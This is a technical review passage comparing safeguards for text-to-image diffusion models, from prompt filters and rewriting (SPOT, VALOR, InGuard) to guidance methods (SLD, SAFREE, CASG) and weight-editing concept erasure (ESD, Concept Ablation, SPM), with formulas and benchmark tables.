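Lee and colleagues compared SPOT with twelve other methods on three sets of risky prompts: I2P, 932 prompts from a collection called Unsafe Diffusion, and CoProV2, which has 8,000 test prompts in seven categories. They counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. For utility they used 3,000 COCO captions. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including IPR, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly after looking at the resulting images:

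| Method | Inappropriate, CoProV2 | Inappropriate, I2P | Inappropriate, Unsafe Diffusion | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | COCO captions left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 51% | 36% | 52% | 32.34 | 33.42 | – |
| Latent Guard | 6% | 16% | 10% | 33.59 | 33.26 | – |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 32.61 | 33.28 | 92.4% |
| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 37.78 | 30.10 | 54.9% |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 32.46 | 33.36 | 97.7% |

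SPOT produced the fewest inappropriate images on every risky set, and its COCO scores were almost the same as the original model's. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL. Across the three models and three risky sets, SPOT removed between 83% and 96% of the inappropriate images. Under four kinds of adversarial attack on CoProV2, the share of inappropriate images rose from 4% to at most 6%.

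SPOT leads the best competitor in each of the nine tests by only one to five percentage points, and the smallest gap may be classifier error. The gaps sound larger as relative reductions, which are 14% to 60% in this comparison and 14.2% to 44.4% over strong baselines in the abstract. SPOT's advantage is clearer on harmless captions. IPR comes close to SPOT on I2P, but it rewrites almost half of the harmless captions and has a much worse FID.

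Latent Guard's CLIPScore overstates its performance because it covers only the captions the filter let through. Lee and colleagues report that Latent Guard often produced black images for COCO captions.

VALOR's developers, Zhao and colleagues, reported that it removed at least 98% of harmful content in each I2P category they tested, but Lee and colleagues found that it only halved the share of inappropriate images on I2P. The two groups used different set-ups, and each had its own method to promote. SPOT's figures also come from its developers, so it may also do worse when someone else tests it.

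Zhao and colleagues also tested rewriting every prompt instead of only the risky ones. On their prompts about offensive combinations, 91.5% of images were safe with no safeguard, 96.8% with VALOR, and 97.3% with every prompt rewritten. VALOR rewrote 6.5% of the harmless prompts, while gaining the extra half a percentage point meant rewriting all of them.

### Computing time

None of these systems changes the image model, so a developer can add them to a new model with little preparation. Latent Guard trains in about 30 minutes on one consumer GPU. It then checks a prompt against 578 concepts in about one millisecond, using about 13 MB of memory, and each blocked prompt saves the compute of generating an image.

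Rewriting takes longer. Zhao and colleagues timed VALOR with four language models on A100 GPUs. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image took 1.8 seconds without VALOR and between 2.5 and 4.3 seconds with it. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the time rose from 35.5 seconds to between 37.0 and 37.7, an increase of about 5%. Rewriting takes roughly the same time with any image model, so it adds a smaller percentage to the total when the image model is slower.

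SPOT takes 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.58 seconds with SDXL. These totals include the search, image generation and checks, so they don't show how much time SPOT adds. Using the image check throughout the search would take 1.93 and 2.51 seconds, respectively. Lee and colleagues measured SPOT as 22% faster than VALOR, but on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, which few hobbyists have. The two seven-billion-parameter models together also need about 28 GB of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. A smaller language model would reduce this, but 6% of CoProV2 images were inappropriate with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 3% with the largest Llama model.

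*InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, avoids some of this extra computation by reusing the text encoder's vectors, which the image model computes anyway. A small classifier uses these vectors to grade each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. InGuard blocks unsafe prompts and lets benign ones through. For risky prompts, it adjusts the vectors directly, much as SAFREE does, so it doesn't need a language model to rewrite them.

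InGuard also checks the image partway through denoising. It gets a rough estimate of the final latent from the denoiser's prediction, and a classifier trained on latents checks this estimate without running the decoder. If the classifier finds a problem, InGuard stops generating, which saves 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps.

On five recent models, InGuard achieved a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, about the same as or better than separate checks on the prompt and the finished image. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than those checks did. The test covered pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. However, the developers generated the training and test prompts by the same process, so InGuard may do worse on other kinds of requests.

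### Harmless prompts that look risky

COCO captions are an easy test of selectivity because few resemble a risky request. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases with 1,800 harmless prompts that touch on subjects such as violence, sex, crime and privacy. They also wrote harmful counterparts for most of these prompts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

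| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with image checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through its programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

These rates are far higher than in everyday use because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. Some refusals may also have been justified, since 5% to 11% of the supposedly harmless prompts led to a harmful picture.

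Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two rates. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their table contains exceptions. DALL·E 3's API was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts than either. On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful ones, so a better filter could make it safer while refusing fewer harmless prompts.

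Rewriting can reduce these refusals, but it often changes what the user asked for. VALOR, for instance, forbids its language model to use the words "zombie" or "blood", which would hinder someone designing a Halloween poster. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts in two categories, then checked by hand whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. In the sexual content category 66.2% did, and in the illegal activities category 44.0% did. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, usually kept the meaning, but replacing the sensitive words often lost it.

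With Imagen 3, rewriting reduced refusals of harmless prompts about illegal activities from 48% to 2%. However, the share of these prompts that produced the picture the user had asked for fell from 52% to at most 44%, because the other rewrites changed the meaning. If the system had rewritten only the refused prompts, and 44% of those had kept their meaning, up to 73% of all the prompts could have produced what the user wanted.

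## Safe Latent Diffusion and later methods that steer each generation

Some safeguards change the calculation at each denoising step without changing the model's weights. An operator can therefore adjust their strength, or the list of unwanted content, for each user. But most of these safeguards add computation to every image, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Researchers usually compare new methods of this kind with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built on the same principle as classifier-free guidance.

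### The safety term

SLD makes a third prediction at each step, for a text that describes unsafe content, and uses it to move the image away from that content. The default text lists 20 terms, including "hate", "suicide", "nudity" and "weapons". An operator can add or remove terms without any training. Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ be the predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the unsafe text. The sampler then uses

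$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma\bigr],\qquad \gamma=\mu\odot(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Without the safety term $\gamma$, this is ordinary guidance with scale $s$. The difference $\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the direction towards unsafe content, and the formula subtracts it. Doing so everywhere would also alter the harmless parts of a picture, so SLD calculates a separate scale $\mu$ for every number in the latent (the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element):

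$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;s_u\,\lvert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u\rvert\bigr) & \text{where } \epsilon_c-\epsilon_u<\lambda\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Schramowski and colleagues print max in place of min, but they describe a cap at 1, which requires min. The threshold $\lambda$ decides where the safety term applies, and a higher threshold includes more of the latent. The constant $s_u$ is so large that the scale works almost like a switch. At the medium setting of 1,000, a gap of only 0.001 between the two predictions brings the scale to its cap. The threshold test is also rough because it uses the signed difference, so it applies the safety term even where the prompt's prediction lies far below the unsafe one and the two have little in common.

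Two further devices limit and focus the changes. During a warm-up of up to 15 steps, the sampler leaves the safety term out, so that the prompt alone determines the composition. Momentum then adds a running average $\nu$ of earlier safety terms. With $k$ for the number of the step,

$$\gamma_k=\mu\odot(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s_m\nu_k,\qquad \nu_{k+1}=\beta\,\nu_k+(1-\beta)\,\gamma_k$$

Adding a running average of past corrections strengthens the correction wherever its direction stays the same, which helps remove unsafe content that fills much of the picture. The average starts at zero and already builds up during the warm-up.

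Over 50 steps, the third prediction brings the total to 150 evaluations. The warm-up doesn't reduce this number when the method uses momentum, because the running average includes the third prediction from the start. The weakest setting has no momentum, so a program could skip that prediction for the first 15 steps and make 135 evaluations.

### What the four settings achieve

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and used each to generate ten images for every I2P prompt. They counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

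| Setting | Warm-up steps | $s_u$ | $\lambda$ | $s_m$ | $\beta$ | Inappropriate, I2P | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

These results correspond to erasure proportions of 26%, 51%, 67% and 77%. The true reductions are probably larger, because the classifiers had a false alarm rate of about 9%. The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but can leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two stronger settings add progressively more clothing.

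FID rose by about four points between no safeguard and the Max setting, while the match between prompt and image hardly changed. People also compared pictures with and without SLD. For each setting, between 59% and 64% of the answers rated the SLD picture as good as the original or better. These figures count ties in SLD's favour, so they don't support Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that users slightly preferred SLD. Between 36% and 41% preferred the original, and the share that preferred SLD could be smaller than that.

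SLD also reduced a bias that no prompt filter would catch. When the researchers prompted the model with "body" preceded by the name or adjective of each of 50 countries, an average of 35% of the pictures showed nudity, and over 75% did for Japan. With SLD's Strong setting, the average fell to about 9% and the figure for Japan to 12%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on strictly filtered data, produced less nudity on this test than version 1.4 alone but more than version 1.4 with SLD. Using SLD with version 2.0 worked best. Even so, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe images from the training data, since SLD relies on what the model has learned about unsafe content.

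### Negative prompts as a cheaper alternative

A negative prompt puts the same unsafe text in place of the empty prompt. The two formulas are closely related. If $\mu$ equals 1 everywhere and there is no momentum, SLD becomes the first of these expressions, and a negative prompt gives the second:

$$\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

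They differ only in the starting point, which guidance doesn't amplify. This explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that the Max setting, with its very high threshold and no warm-up, often behaves like a negative prompt.

On I2P, the negative prompt left 18% of images inappropriate, about the same as the Medium setting, with two-thirds of the computation. The Strong and Max settings removed more. Schramowski and colleagues object that a negative prompt offers less control and always changes the picture considerably, but their main COCO comparison leaves it out, so the evidence for larger changes is mostly example pictures. They also object that users rely on negative prompts to keep out things like blurred faces, and can't do this if a safeguard is using the negative prompt.

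### SAFREE: removing the unsafe part of the prompt's vectors

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, moved most of the work from the noise predictions to the prompt's vectors. An operator first lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these become the columns of a matrix $C$. All the weighted sums of the columns form the unsafe subspace, and the matrix

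$$P_C=C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

projects any vector onto it. Subtracting the projection leaves the part of the vector that is unrelated to the listed phrases.

SAFREE then identifies the tokens (words or word fragments) that bring the prompt close to this subspace. It leaves out one token $i$ at a time, averages the vectors of the others to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures the distance from the subspace, $\lVert(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger distance means that the missing token was pulling the prompt closer to the unsafe subspace. SAFREE flags the token if the distance is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.

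It replaces each flagged vector $p$ with

$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

and keeps the rest. The second projection, $P_{\mathcal I}$, keeps the result within the space that the prompt's own averaged vectors span, so that the denoiser receives something resembling a normal prompt. Because this projection comes last, it can bring back a little of what the first one removed.

The program uses the altered vectors for only some of the steps. It sets the number of these steps by rounding $10\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}}))$. The more the projection changes a prompt, the more steps use the altered vectors. Because the cosine lies between $-1$ and 1, the number is always between 5 and 9.

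The last part of SAFREE works on the image features, which a Fourier transform splits into low frequencies, which carry layout and colour, and high frequencies, which carry detail. SAFREE compares the low frequencies under the original and altered prompts and weakens some of those under the altered one. According to the formula, these are the components that are larger than under the original prompt, but according to the accompanying text, they are the smaller ones. This part matters less than the projection. On one adversarial set, projection alone reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 41.7%, and the complete method reduced it to 38.4%.

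Yoon and colleagues tested how well methods prevent nudity in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They calculated FID against the original model's pictures instead of real photographs, so it measures how much each method changes harmless pictures.

| Method | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, four adversarial sets | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | TIFA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.8% | 69.7–98.7% | – | 31.3 | 0.803 | – |
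| SLD, Medium | 14.2% | 64.6–94.2% | 31.47 | 31.0 | 0.782 | – |
| SLD, Max | 11.5% | 47.9–83.7% | 50.51 | 28.5 | 0.720 | 9.82 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 11.4–58.5% | 36.35 | 31.1 | 0.790 | 9.85 |

SAFREE removed 81% of the unsafe I2P images, compared with 35% for SLD at Max, and did less damage to harmless pictures. Both methods took about 45% longer than models with edited weights, which needed 6.78 seconds per image in the same test (100 steps on one A6000 GPU). SAFREE avoids SLD's third prediction for unsafe text, but its extra time probably comes from its frequency filter, which needs features for two versions of the prompt.

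### Conflicts between several kinds of harm

Blocking only nudity is easier than blocking everything on the long lists that operators need in practice. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested SLD with a single unsafe text that covers several kinds of harm. They ran SLD on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and changed only the unsafe text.

| Unsafe text covers | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
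|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no safeguard) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from hate produced 26 more sexual images out of 500, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. The increase also depends on the set-up. A similar increase appeared with SAFREE, but it almost vanished with a more detailed list of hate terms, and there was none on Stable Diffusion 3.

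The loss of protection with a long list is much larger and more consistent. Going from sexual content alone to all seven categories raised the share of harmful images from 3.2% to 48.8%. The share rose from 32.6% to 63.0% with SAFREE, and from 7.8% to 18.2% with SLD on Stable Diffusion 3. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel one another. They plotted each category's direction and found that some pointed opposite ways and that these relations changed from step to step.

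This finding also casts doubt on SAFREE's lead over SLD. When both methods target only sexual content, SLD leaves 3.2% of the images harmful and SAFREE leaves 32.6%, the reverse of the ranking Yoon and colleagues found. SLD may have done badly in their test because its default list covers much more than nudity.

The remedy is to steer away from one category at a time. Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG) makes a separate prediction $\epsilon_{u_i}$ for each category $i$ and picks the one whose direction is closest to the prompt's:

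$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\cos\bigl(\epsilon_{u_i}-\epsilon_\varnothing,\;\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing\bigr)$$

SLD then uses only that category, and the choice can change at every step. SAFREE instead picks the category whose projection removes the most from the prompt. The table gives the share of harmful images on four prompt sets, including T2VSafetyBench, which was written for video models.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 | COCO FID | Seconds per image |
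|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | – | – |
| SLD, Max | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 52.11 | 4.0 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 52.00 | 10.3 |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 43.78 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 46.25 | 3.98 |

CASG improved safety in every test without making SLD's harmless images worse. But when it chooses among seven categories, SLD needs nine predictions per step, or 450 over 50 steps, and generation took 2.58 times as long on an H100 GPU. With SAFREE, choosing the category takes almost no time, but the gains are smaller.

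Simpler methods may provide much of CASG's benefit with less computation. When Xiang and colleagues replaced SLD's keywords with synonyms, without using CASG, the share of harmful images on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. That is about two-thirds of CASG's improvement, with no extra computation. They also had GPT-4o choose the category from the prompt before generation began. This came close to CASG on I2P and T2VSafetyBench, where 11.6% and 12.3% of images were harmful, but on Unsafe Diffusion the share was 20.1%, higher than with plain SLD. Some Unsafe Diffusion prompts are ambiguous, and a category chosen in advance can't change as the image develops.

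### Changing the denoiser's internal activations

A program can change the denoiser's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of adjusting the denoiser's input or output. This can take very little time per image because it doesn't need another full prediction. Finding the activations that correspond to a concept is difficult and requires preparation.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this with sparse autoencoders. Such a network rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection:

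$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$. Because only a few features are active at once, many come to represent something recognisable, such as butterflies or a brick pattern.

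Cywiński and Deja recorded activations from two cross-attention blocks while the model ran 81,600 prompts for 50 steps each. At about two seconds per image, generating the pictures alone would take around 45 hours. Storing everything in 16-bit numbers would take about 2.7 terabytes per block. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's average activation $a_i$ on images with the concept, $D_c$, and without it, $D_{\neg c}$:

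$$\text{score}_i=\frac{a_i(D_c)}{\sum_j a_j(D_c)}-\frac{a_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j a_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

They calculated this separately for each denoising step and selected the highest-scoring features, about two per object on average. During generation, the autoencoder encodes the activations, and the program multiplies any selected feature that is unusually active by a negative number, which reverses the feature instead of just removing it. The decoder then turns the result back into activations for the next layer. The whole process adds about 10% to the generation time.

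The tests used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 objects. SAeUron removed the chosen style from 96.8% of pictures, while classifiers still recognised other styles in 98.7% and the objects in 98.1%. It was less successful with objects, removing 84.2% of them, and the style remained recognisable in only 76.8% of the object-removal tests. These figures don't measure how well the method removes nudity or violence, which take more varied forms than a single object.

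Nothing in its training specifies which concepts matter, so the autoencoder may spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove. *SAEmnesia* (2025) addresses this with supervised training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that gives different concepts different patterns of features.

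Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, avoid training altogether. They run the model on pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and record the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the image separately. Scores that combine the activations with the layers' weights show which activations matter more for the unwanted concept than for the harmless prompt. These form a mask $M$ of ones and zeros. During generation, the program changes the activations $x$ in every feed-forward layer to

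$$x' = M\odot x_{\text{avg}}+(1-M)\odot x$$

where $x_{\text{avg}}$ is the stored average from the harmless prompts. The preparation took 293 seconds. The protected model then generated 1,000 images in 800 seconds on RTX 4090 hardware, compared with 700 to 800 seconds for two models with fine-tuned weights, so the replacement takes little or no extra time.

With ActErase, the attack success rate on adversarial prompts was at most 1.2%. On I2P, NudeNet found 665 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and six in those from ActErase. Armpits, bellies and feet made up 302 of the original detections and three of the remaining six, so ActErase suppressed harmless body parts about as thoroughly as sexual ones. That could mean the people are now fully dressed, or that the pictures contain fewer people.

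The COCO results are mixed too. FID improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, while CLIPScore fell from 31.38 to 30.42. The mask is the same for every prompt, so harmless requests also have activations replaced. The method is also sensitive to the mask threshold. A threshold of 0.01 left 1.9% of images unsafe. Raising it to 0.02 reduced this to 0.7% but more than doubled FID, to 36.73, and replacing every activation raised FID to 84.57.

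### Limiting the change to part of the picture

Unsafe content often occupies only part of an image. If a prompt leads to a naked person in a garden, a safeguard only needs to add clothes, but SLD can change the garden as well. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the change to certain denoising steps and certain regions of the image.

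The method divides each kind of harm into sub-concepts. Nudity, for example, includes "naked body" and "suggestive pose", each with a harmless counterpart such as "clothed body". At every step, the method compares the direction of the prompt with that of the harm as a whole, much as CASG does. It becomes active once the cosine similarity between the two passes a threshold, and stays active for the remaining steps.

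To find the right places, the program uses cross-attention to map where the latent responds to unsafe phrases. It makes another map from example pictures, which can catch content that the prompt only hints at. Each position goes to the sub-concept with the strongest response, which gives a mask $M_f$ for every sub-concept $f$. The new prediction is

$$\bar\epsilon=\tilde\epsilon+s_h\sum_f M_f\odot\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{safe},f}-\epsilon_{\text{harm},f}\bigr)$$

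where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the ordinary guided prediction and $s_h$ sets the strength. Each region moves away from its own sub-concept and towards the harmless counterpart. The masks have soft edges, so the background still changes slightly.

Kil and colleagues had an image-reading model label each result as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. The last label covers pictures that have lost the subject of the prompt, which an ordinary classifier would count as a success. The model's labels matched those of human judges 83% of the time. The table counts both safe and partly unsafe pictures as acceptable. It covers seven categories of I2P prompts, using the 60 prompts in each that Q16 rated most toxic. FID again compares the pictures with the original model's.

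| Method | Acceptable, one category at a time | Acceptable, all seven at once | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.0% | – | – | 0.268 |
| SLD, Max | 39.5% | 44.3% | 18.46 | 0.244 |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% | 8.96 | 0.264 |
| Spatial guidance | 73.6% | 73.1% | 6.31 | 0.263 |

SAFREE again lost much of its effect when it had to cover all seven categories. Spatial guidance lost almost none, because it can steer different regions of the image away from different harms. SLD didn't get worse in this test, so a longer list of categories doesn't always weaken it.

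The best evidence that the masks protect the rest of the picture comes from a set of adversarial nudity prompts, on which 11.4% of SLD's pictures at Max no longer contained a recognisable person, compared with 5.1% for SAFREE and 1.3% for spatial guidance. The low FID on COCO is weaker evidence, because most of those captions should never activate the method. Acting only when necessary also matters. When Kil and colleagues kept the masks but removed the timing rule, the similarity between prompts and images fell from 0.255 to 0.240, and the share of acceptable pictures fell from 73.6% to 63.8%.

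Spatial guidance is the slowest method here because it needs two more predictions per step for every sub-concept. On an RTX 3090 GPU, an image took about 5.3 times as long as it did without a safeguard. Kil and colleagues point out that with 10 steps their method is at least as safe as its competitors with 50, and over three times as fast, but an operator could also run the other methods with fewer steps. Spatial guidance also requires someone to write phrases for each new kind of harm and choose settings for it. A language model drafted the phrase lists for these tests, and the researchers edited them lightly. The best strength ranged from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment.

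## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning a concept out of the weights

Fine-tuning avoids the two main drawbacks of steering because it adds no computation to each image and changes the weights themselves. The best-known fine-tuning method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no training images.

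### How a frozen copy sets the target

ESD starts with two identical copies of the denoiser. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, and training changes the weights $\theta$ of the other. The aim is to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then turns the formula into a target for the noise prediction:

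$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the direction that classifier-free guidance uses, and the minus sign reverses it. Training minimises the squared error

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right]$$

At each training step, the copy being trained produces a partly denoised image for the prompt $c$. The frozen copy makes two predictions for that image, one with the prompt and one without, which together determine the training target. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with one image per step.

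If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for a single number in the latent without a prompt and 0.5 for "nudity", then with $\eta=1$ the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The copy being trained also starts at 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.36, and training moves its prediction towards −0.1.

When a user types "nudity" with a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, assuming it still predicts 0.2 without a prompt. Guidance now pushes the image away from nudity as hard as it used to push towards it. With $\eta=0$, the target would be 0.2 and the word would have no effect.

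### Which layers to train

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the edit mostly takes effect when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help draw the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it.

ESD-x is better for erasing artistic styles. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also changed images in other painters' styles, while ESD-x left them largely unchanged. ESD-u is better for erasing nudity because many I2P prompts produce nudity without naming it. On the sexual prompts in I2P, 35% of the original model's images were inappropriate. ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%, both at strength $\eta=3$.

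### Results for nudity, art and objects

NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's I2P images and in 134 of ESD-u's, a reduction of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on strictly filtered data, produced 417 such images. The filtering may therefore have roughly halved nudity on these prompts, although the new text encoder could also have contributed. ESD-u reduced nudity further, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train Stable Diffusion 2.0.

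A stronger edit removes slightly more nudity but does much more damage. Gandikota and colleagues measured the damage by having a classifier identify ordinary objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, in the edited models' pictures.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in accuracy on objects | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 14.50 |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
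| 10 | 92% | 34% | – |

The strongest setting removed nine percentage points more nudity than the weakest, but did nearly five times as much damage to objects. FID improved at $\eta=1$ despite the damage, which Gandikota and colleagues suggest is because COCO contains no nudity.

Erasing nudity did little to reduce other harms. On I2P's violence prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell only from 43% to 37%. Erasing the whole list of terms from Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) lowered it to 24%, but SLD itself lowered it to 14% at its Max setting.

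To test the erasure of artistic styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as genuine works by a similar artist. After erasure, the average fell to 1.12 with ESD-x, 2.00 with SLD and 2.22 with a negative prompt. Imitations of artists whose styles were not meant to be erased averaged 2.92, 2.50 and 2.44, respectively. ESD-x removed the target style most completely and preserved other styles best, though it still weakened them a little.

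Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Erasing one of ten classes reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but also reduced its accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "church" often removed only details such as crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures.

### Anchors, small adapters and selected weights

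ESD specifies what to move away from and leaves open what should appear instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, fill this gap with an anchor concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, their method (Concept Ablation) teaches the model to treat "Grumpy Cat" as "cat". With $a$ for the anchor prompt and $w_t$ for a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss is

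$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert\,\mathrm{sg}\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a)\bigr)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy picture of an ordinary cat. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training holds the anchor's prediction fixed and changes only the prediction for Grumpy Cat. This also avoids keeping a second network in memory. In the numerical example, if the model predicted 0.3 for the anchor, the target would be 0.3 instead of −0.1, which is a much smaller change.

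The gentler target did little harm to unrelated pictures. COCO FID averaged 16.99 after an edit, compared with 16.35 before. The method also worked on eight pictures that the model had memorised from its training data, reducing the average share of near copies among images from the matching prompts from 60.1% to 0.3%. Kumari and colleagues could also erase the combination "kids with guns" without erasing children or guns. However, a model with "Van Gogh" erased still generated *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave only the title, and its imitations of Monet sometimes got worse.

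Another way to limit damage is to change fewer weights. Many methods freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies a layer's output. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) introduced the semi-permeable membrane (SPM), which uses the smallest possible adapter. If a layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx+(u^\top x)\,v$$

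with just two trained vectors, $u$ and $v$. An input at right angles to $u$ passes through unchanged. Training also holds the predictions for other concepts in place, and the program weakens the adapter when a prompt is far from the erased concept.

SPM preserves pictures well but often fails to erase the target concept. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested it on I2P prompts that tend to produce nudity. The original model produced nudity for 51% of the prompts, compared with 25% after SPM and 8% after ESD.

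MACE (2024) is designed to erase up to 100 concepts. It trains a separate adapter for each concept, then merges the adapters into a single model. Kumari and colleagues had instead combined the training data for several concepts, which worked without extra damage, but only for four at a time.

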